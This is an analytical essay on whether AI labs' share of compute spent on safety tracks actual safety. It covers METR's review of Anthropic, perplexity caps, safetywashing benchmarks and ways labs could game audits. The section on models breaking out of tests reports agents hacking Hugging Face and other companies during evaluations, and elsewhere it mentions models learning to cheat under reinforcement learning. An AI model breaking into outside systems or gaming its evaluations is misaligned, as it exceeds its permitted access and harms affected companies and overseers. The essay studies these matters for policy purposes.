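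METR had started work at Anthropic on August 12, before the essay appeared. Until October 29, a team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff interviewed about 15 employees and studied benchmark scores for unreleased models, training compute, headcount and the company's use of AI. METR didn't ask to try the unreleased models itself. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models for the analysis.

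Most of the team judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast in October 2026 as it had been between March 2024 and October 2025. The main published evidence is an index that combines many benchmarks. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores on it had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The interval covers uncertainty in each model's score, but not the choice of models. When METR added other developers' models, the figure fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'. METR wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure was 1.3 or 3.

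METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. This matters for judging labs by their safety share, because Anthropic could have given safety the same percentage of its compute throughout the period while its models improved at twice the earlier rate. Its safety research may have sped up too, since safety and capabilities researchers can use the same AI, but METR's estimate doesn't cover that.

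In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) explains why researchers must have sped up by much more than a factor of two. She works at METR but had no part in the study. Progress comes from better algorithms and more training compute. If each used to supply half of that progress and compute keeps growing at the old rate, algorithms have to improve three times as fast to double overall progress. If labor and compute for experiments matter equally for finding better algorithms, tripling that rate without more compute takes nine times as much labor. Cotra's own estimate of the speedup is four to nine times, or perhaps about ten once she allows for good ideas getting harder to find. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff put their own speedup at about 12, which METR regards as very loose evidence.

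Anthropic could redact anything in METR's report that wasn't already public, and the evidence it removed included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. METR reports that Anthropic said it wanted to keep out information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder and now its responsible scaling officer, admitted that the redactions would make the work harder for outsiders to check. By Brinsa's account, he defended them by saying that the missing details had commercial value and might help rivals speed up their own research. Either a company worried about the race or one that only wanted to protect its lead could sincerely give this reason. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) suggests that Congress could get around the redactions by demanding the full version.

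Partway through the study, before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between capabilities and safety. The check could have shown whether the company's 6% figure for July was accurate and typical.

Gyges argues that METR couldn't be a meaningful check on Anthropic because it has too few staff, some of them have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority it grants. One member of the team turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and METR had a colleague without that conflict review this person's work. These worries are reasonable, but METR didn't simply repeat the company's account. In August Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR calculated from the private version of the same document that one important indicator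 implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

The difference matters because a doubling caused by AI is a warning threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had crossed the threshold. Cotra thinks Anthropic has crossed it since. In the filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic says it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

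None of this proves that Amodei's call was insincere. METR measured progress since October 2025, so nearly all of the acceleration came before the essay. Letting evaluators in was also a risk for Anthropic, since their findings could encourage regulators to act, although investors may be pleased to learn that a company is improving its products twice as fast. Still, anyone who judges Anthropic by what it gives up for the sake of restraint should consider the two parts of the essay separately. The company has acted on access for evaluators, with large exceptions, but it hasn't yet slowed down in any way that outsiders can see.

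### Limiting capabilities work

A lab can meet a minimum safety share and keep accelerating, so such a minimum indirectly addresses the worry that labs are moving too fast. Some recent proposals would limit capabilities work itself.

Dean and Larsen want labs to move compute out of capabilities research and mainly to customers. Each lab would log every job on its chips, recording who ran it, on what hardware and with which code or data. It would classify the jobs and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, along with descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects it had classed as non-capabilities research. An outside auditor would check the results.

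One estimate is that, with extra safeguards, the error in auditing a lab's compute use could stay around 6% even if the lab tried hard to cheat. If that means 6% of all compute, auditors could easily confirm a cut in capabilities research from 64% to 20%, but not that a lab spent 4% on safety, because the possible error would be larger than the figure itself.

A lab can use the freed chips to serve paying customers, so this kind of slowdown costs it less than leaving them idle. Labs should therefore be more willing to accept it. Accepting it would also be weaker evidence of commitment, but a government trying to reduce risk has no reason to make restraint more expensive than necessary.

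OpenAI's leaders prefer to limit the models. Altman and Brockman proposed in their November essay that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities, and pass each limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. Their chief scientist had already suggested a yardstick. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues for using perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of a text after its first stage of training, called pretraining. Developers usually work with its logarithm, called loss:

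perplexity = e^loss

OpenAI tests its models on private code that it keeps out of their training. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, or a perplexity of 2.7, meaning that on average it was as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.7 equally likely word fragments. The Rupture Brief reports that models began solving open mathematical problems at a loss of about 0.76, or a perplexity of 2.1. Pachocki admits that publishing the figures shows competitors where OpenAI stands, so the disclosure was a small sacrifice.

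Anthropic followed less than two weeks later. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published the company's own loss curve and offered to work on shared measures, but he objects to using loss as a limit. Each lab tests on its own code, so their scores aren't comparable. Loss also leaves out reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, about 0.904, but they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's capability index. Kaplan warns that labs with a cap on pretraining would do more reinforcement learning instead, which "may be a more dangerous path". This objection is serious because several experiments in which models learned to cheat involved reinforcement learning.

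In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) think an independent group could easily solve the first problem by building a shared test. They worry more about cheating. For example, a lab could train a very capable model never to write the letter Z. The model would give every Z in the test a probability of zero, so its perplexity would be infinite and it would appear far less capable than the limit allows. Auditors would notice this trick, but they might miss subtler ones.

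Labs could also keep inventing better training methods while a perplexity cap was in force, then advance very quickly once it ended. Larsen and colleagues note that limits on capabilities compute have a similar weakness, since a lab can move its chips back to capabilities work. They would still welcome a perplexity cap, preferably alongside other limits, because even a temporary delay gives people more time to prepare.

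Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* gives a rough estimate of how much reinforcement learning and other improvements after pretraining would weaken the cap. Among open models whose pretrained versions had the same perplexity, capabilities rose 52% as fast as those of the best open models overall (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If closed models behave the same way, a cap could at most roughly halve the speed of progress. For Anthropic, that would mean returning to roughly its pace before October 2025. Ivanov doubts that the result would transfer neatly, since labs that couldn't improve pretraining would put more effort into everything else.

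Someone would have to enforce any of these limits. Altman and Brockman name no outside verifier in their essay, and Pachocki doesn't say in his who would decide whether a lab had crossed a limit. Kaplan suggests evaluators who work inside the labs. For a cap on capabilities compute, they would need to check how a lab divides its chips between capabilities and other work. Anthropic dropped a similar check from METR's study.

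## Whether spending ratios track safety in practice

As of December 2026, researchers cannot test whether labs that devote a larger share of their chips to safety build safer models. They lack comparable shares from each lab, agreement on which outcomes count as safe, enough labs to compare, and a way to separate the effect of safety spending from the effects of a lab's size and caution. They could start testing if auditors could confirm how every frontier lab divides its chips.

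### What a test would need

Anthropic's 6% covers one week at one lab, and attempts to get comparable figures from others have mostly failed. For its *AI Safety Index* (2026), the Future of Life Institute asked nine AI companies roughly how many full-time technical staff worked on their safety teams. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta named teams but gave no numbers. Only Z.ai, a Chinese developer, gave a number ("10+"), and its team works on product safety, such as blocking prompts that get around a model's safeguards.

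Even with perfect figures, there are too few labs to show reliably whether safety's share of spending tracks safety. Suppose the true correlation between the two is 0.5, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Researchers would need about 29 labs to have an 80% chance of detecting it by the usual statistical standard. With the nine companies in the Index, their chance would be about 27%. If they compared only Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta and found no correlation, the true value could still be anywhere from −0.96 to 0.96. More frequent reports wouldn't help much, because 26 reports a year from the same lab mostly reflect the same managers' choices.

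Cautious managers may both fund more safety research and hold back risky models, so a high share could accompany a good safety record without causing it. Lab size could also obscure the share's effect, since a large lab may have a low share, very capable models and more ways to cause harm. The best evidence would come from a law that made some labs raise their share and left others alone, as the Dodd-Frank Act did when it required some banks to have risk officers. A lab could also experiment by randomly choosing which of its models get extra safety compute, then paying outsiders to attack all of them. Gan calculates how much a higher share lowers the risk of catastrophe, but his model assumes that safety research works, so it can't be used to test that assumption.

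### Safety scores that track capability

Researchers would also have to choose an outcome, and some popular safety tests are poor candidates. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) examined whether common safety benchmarks measure anything besides general ability. They combined the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of knowledge, reasoning and math into the single capability score that best explained the differences between the models, which accounted for about 71% of the variation. They then checked how closely each safety benchmark's ranking of the models matched the ranking by capability.

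Researchers had used both MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena as tests of alignment. MT-Bench, which uses a language model to grade answers to 80 questions, had a 79% correlation with general capabilities. For Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, the correlation was 62%. By comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. MT-Bench scores were also closely linked to training compute, so a lab could improve its "alignment" score just by training a bigger model. Ren and colleagues use the term "safetywashing" for presenting such gains as progress on safety.

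If researchers used MT-Bench to judge labs, those with the most training compute would tend to look safest, whatever they spent on safety. If the biggest labs also had the lowest safety shares, a low share would even seem to make a lab safer. Switching to a benchmark that doesn't track capability removes this error, but Ren and colleagues point out that a low correlation with capability doesn't make a benchmark good.

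"Safetywashing" recommended reporting how strongly new safety benchmarks correlate with capability. Two years later, four of the 37 indicators in the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index were still safety benchmarks. The institute treats those scores as a minimum standard, and several of its reviewers noted that companies with strong scores had also released products that did serious harm.

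### What the AI Safety Index measures

The Index is the broadest comparison of labs available, and its overall grades can look like the outcome measure needed to test whether safety's share of resources tracks safety. Seven reviewers graded the companies in six areas, using evidence up to June 3, 2026. They could weigh the indicators within each area as they liked. The Future of Life Institute averaged their grades for each area, then averaged the six areas. On its scale, where 4.0 is an A, Anthropic scored highest with 2.66, a C+. OpenAI scored 2.28, Google DeepMind 2.01 and Meta 1.32. The French company Mistral scored lowest, with 0.33.

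None of the 37 indicators measures safety's share of compute, money or staff, so resources affect the grades only indirectly. For example, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud got slightly better grades for their safety frameworks because they had dedicated safety teams. Another indicator covers published safety research. The institute counted 46 relevant publications from Anthropic between 2023 and May 2026, 40 from Google DeepMind, 28 from OpenAI, nine from Meta, four from Alibaba Cloud and none from the other four companies.

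Ranking the companies by these counts gives nearly the same order as ranking them by overall score, with a correlation of about 0.9. This isn't strong evidence that more safety research makes a lab safer, because the research is part of the score. A rich lab can also afford both more papers and better documentation of its safety practices. Even if more research did make a lab safer, the counts measure amounts, so they would be weak evidence about the share of resources spent on safety.

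The Index mostly grades what companies do and disclose, which is only indirect evidence of how much harm their models cause. Ten of the indicators are about sharing information. The Future of Life Institute says that it often can't tell poor transparency from poor practice, that it has to assume companies' official reports are true, and that it may undervalue safety culture. Mistral told Axios that the approach penalizes companies that let customers download their models and build in their own safety controls.

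The ranking also depends on which dangers matter most. Anthropic scores higher than OpenAI overall, but both got a D+ for existential safety, which covers their preparations for AI that matches or exceeds people. The institute found no public plan from any of the nine labs that estimated the risk of losing control of such a system. The labs therefore offer no agreed figure that more safety spending would be expected to reduce.

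### Counting research posts

In *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026), Lennart Finke tried to estimate safety's share of research from what labs publish. He collected 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's index. A Gemini model estimated from each title the probability that the work was about safety, and Finke counted the work as safety if that probability was above 50%. He then estimated how the share had changed at each lab up to the end of 2025.

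Safety's share of posts was rising at OpenAI, rising slightly at Google DeepMind and clearly falling at Anthropic. Finke concluded that Anthropic's reputation as the safety company rested mostly on its record around 2023, and that someone judging only by recent output might rank it level with OpenAI. But he also suggested a more innocent explanation for the fall, that Anthropic's product teams had started to publish more.

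He says the result accurately measures something that is only doubtfully related to what he wanted to know. He worries most that he counted every item equally, although an indexed paper and a post on a company's front page can take very different amounts of work. The samples are also small. OpenAI's 59 posts cover ten years, or about six a year, so reclassifying one post could change a typical year's share by about 17 percentage points.

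A reader of Finke's cross-posted version also pointed out that many of Anthropic's safety posts appear only on a separate alignment blog, which Finke hadn't searched. For example, if he had found 20 Anthropic posts in a year, eight of them about safety, the safety share would be 40%. Adding 15 missed safety posts would raise it to 66%. And if Anthropic had moved more of its safety posts to the alignment blog over time, the share would appear to fall even if it was constant.

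Another reader objected that labs rarely publish research that improves their best models, so safety's share of their published work can't show how they divide their effort. A lab that published all its safety research and kept all its capabilities research secret would score 100%. Google DeepMind also publishes a lot of science unrelated to chatbots, which lowers its score. Finke had expected successful capabilities research to become public after about six months, but the reader replied that it rarely does.

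His finding about Anthropic may be compatible with growth in its safety research. The Future of Life Institute counted seven Anthropic safety publications in 2023 and 20 in 2025. If his count and the institute's are both roughly right, the rest of Anthropic's published output grew even faster.

### Models that broke out of tests

Incidents are closer to the outcomes people care about, and in 2026 several models entered outside systems during tests. METR counted about 700 OpenAI agents in the July attack on Hugging Face. Between July 30 and September 9, Anthropic disclosed four break-ins. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) explains that all four happened in misconfigured tests that Anthropic had told its models were simulations. CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (August 2026) and The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked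 three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (September 2026) describe the other cases.

The table compares these incidents with the other evidence. The earlier scores come from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025).

| Lab | Index score, July 2025 | Index score, July 2026 | Safety publications, 2023 to May 2026 | Safety's share of posts, by Finke's count | Known break-ins during tests, 2026 |
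|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 | 2.66 | 46 | Falling | Four incidents |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.28 | 28 | Rising | Hugging Face attack |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 | 2.01 | 40 | Rising slightly | Three companies |
| Meta | 1.06 | 1.32 | 9 | Not counted | One company |

Anthropic, the only lab where Finke found safety's share falling, also improved least in the Index. But with only three labs to compare, there was a one in three chance of this happening by coincidence. The institute also added indicators and a reviewer during the year, which may have affected the scores.

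The incidents seem to suggest the opposite. The four labs in the table are also the top four of the nine in the 2026 Index, whose evidence ended before the break-ins became public. If four of the nine companies were chosen at random, the chance of getting exactly the top four would be one in 126. Taken at face value, this would suggest that good safety practices make models more likely to break into other companies' systems.

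A more likely explanation is that these labs have more capable models, test their models' hacking abilities more, and are more willing to look for incidents and admit to them. Testing for dangerous abilities is safety work, so a lab that raised its safety share could have more incidents of this kind because it ran more tests.

To compare labs fairly, outsiders would need to know how many tests each one ran, how many of these could reach the internet, and how carefully the lab checked the records afterward. A lab with one break-in in 500 tests has fewer incidents than a lab with four in 10,000, but five times the rate. Severity also matters, since an attack by 700 agents isn't equivalent to one model entering one website. Without these details, the incidents are not evidence that a high share fails to make labs safer, and a year without known incidents at a lab with a low share would not be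 evidence that the lab was safe despite spending less of its resources on safety.

### Reaching a third without more safety

If governments or investors rewarded a high safety share, labs would have a reason to raise the figure as cheaply as possible. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, warn of a similar problem with laws that apply only to models above a certain cost or amount of compute. Companies can use any ambiguity in the counting rules to escape such laws.

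Suppose a lab uses 100 units of research compute, six of them for safety, and has to reach the one-third share that some scientists want. It could get there without any new safety research:

| What the lab does | Safety compute | Other research compute | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 6 | 94 | 6% |
| Relabels 15 units of mixed work as safety | 21 | 79 | 21% |
| Adds 6 units of filters that screen customers' requests | 27 | 79 | 25% |
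| Repeats old safety tests on 6 units of idle chips | 33 | 79 | 29% |
| Moves 13 units of capabilities work to an outside company | 33 | 66 | 33% |

Relabeling is easiest for work that has some real safety benefit. A team that trains a model to give answers people prefer could call its work alignment and cite a higher MT-Bench score as its result. Westover and Sheffield note that the simplest way to prevent this would be to count everything an AI company does as capabilities work. But every lab's safety share would then be zero.

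The filters are useful, and a lab shouldn't have a reason to cut them. Casper and colleagues also want accounting rules that don't discourage companies from reducing risk. Reporting filters on a separate line would give the lab credit for them without mixing them with research.

Repeating old tests uses electricity and wears out chips, but the lab learns very little from it. A lab could also waste resources in good faith by giving a safety team more chips than the team could use well.

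Moving work outside the lab is harder to detect. A lab could hire a contractor to run experiments, or use a rival's model to write its research code. Lifland mentions the second as a way around limits on AI research. The rival would report the compute as serving a customer, so it wouldn't appear as research in either company's accounts.

### Audits, samples and penalties

People who want labs to report these figures expect some labs to cheat. Lifland wants auditors to check that the compute they can see is used as the lab claims, and that the lab has no other compute. The second check is meant to catch work moved elsewhere, and it requires an inventory of the lab's chips as well as a record of how the lab used them.

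Dean and Larsen want each lab to describe a random sample of about 30 non-capabilities projects, with projects that used more compute more likely to be chosen. If 10% of the compute in that category had really gone to capabilities, the sample would have a 96% chance of including at least one misclassified project. If only 2% had, the chance would be 45%, though a lab that kept cheating would face another sample two weeks later.

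Readers would still have to recognize that the project was misclassified. If they recognized only one such project in five, the chance of catching the lab that had misclassified 10% would also fall to about 45%. Sampling therefore works well against crude relabeling but much less well against mixed work that a lab can plausibly describe as safety.

A lab also needs to face consequences if auditors catch it misreporting. Dean and Larsen suggest that labs first include the figures in the safety frameworks they publish under California's SB 53, then move them to financial reports or another channel where a false statement carries real liability. Once chief executives and boards could be punished for a mistake, Dean and Larsen expect them to order their own checks. But they admit that executives could still lie, that employees could hide things from executives, and that a figure can become misleading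 without anyone intending to deceive. For instance, a manager classifying a borderline project may sincerely choose the answer that helps the lab meet its target.

The estimate that audits could keep the error near 6% also comes from Dean and Larsen. It depends on measures beyond their basic method. They don't think the basic method could withstand the pressure to cheat that a real slowdown would create. They published the proposal quickly and say in their blog version that they aren't very confident in any particular detail, so it would be unwise to rely on the exact number.

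How useful such an audit would be depends on what the 6% refers to. If it means 6 of every 100 units of total compute, and research uses 68 of them, the error could be almost nine percentage points of research compute. A lab that reported a third might really be at 25%, and one that reported 6% might be anywhere from zero to 15%. An audit could then distinguish those two labs, but not a lab at 6% from one at 10%. If the error is instead 6% of the reported figure, a reported share of 6% would be accurate to within half a point, and an audit could detect even small differences between labs.

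Neither kind of audit would catch the repeated tests in the example, because the lab did use those chips for safety tests. Under the AI Futures Project's rule, safety research counts toward a minimum only once the lab has published it. This would help because other researchers could see that the tests had found nothing new, though someone would still have to read the results and judge their value.
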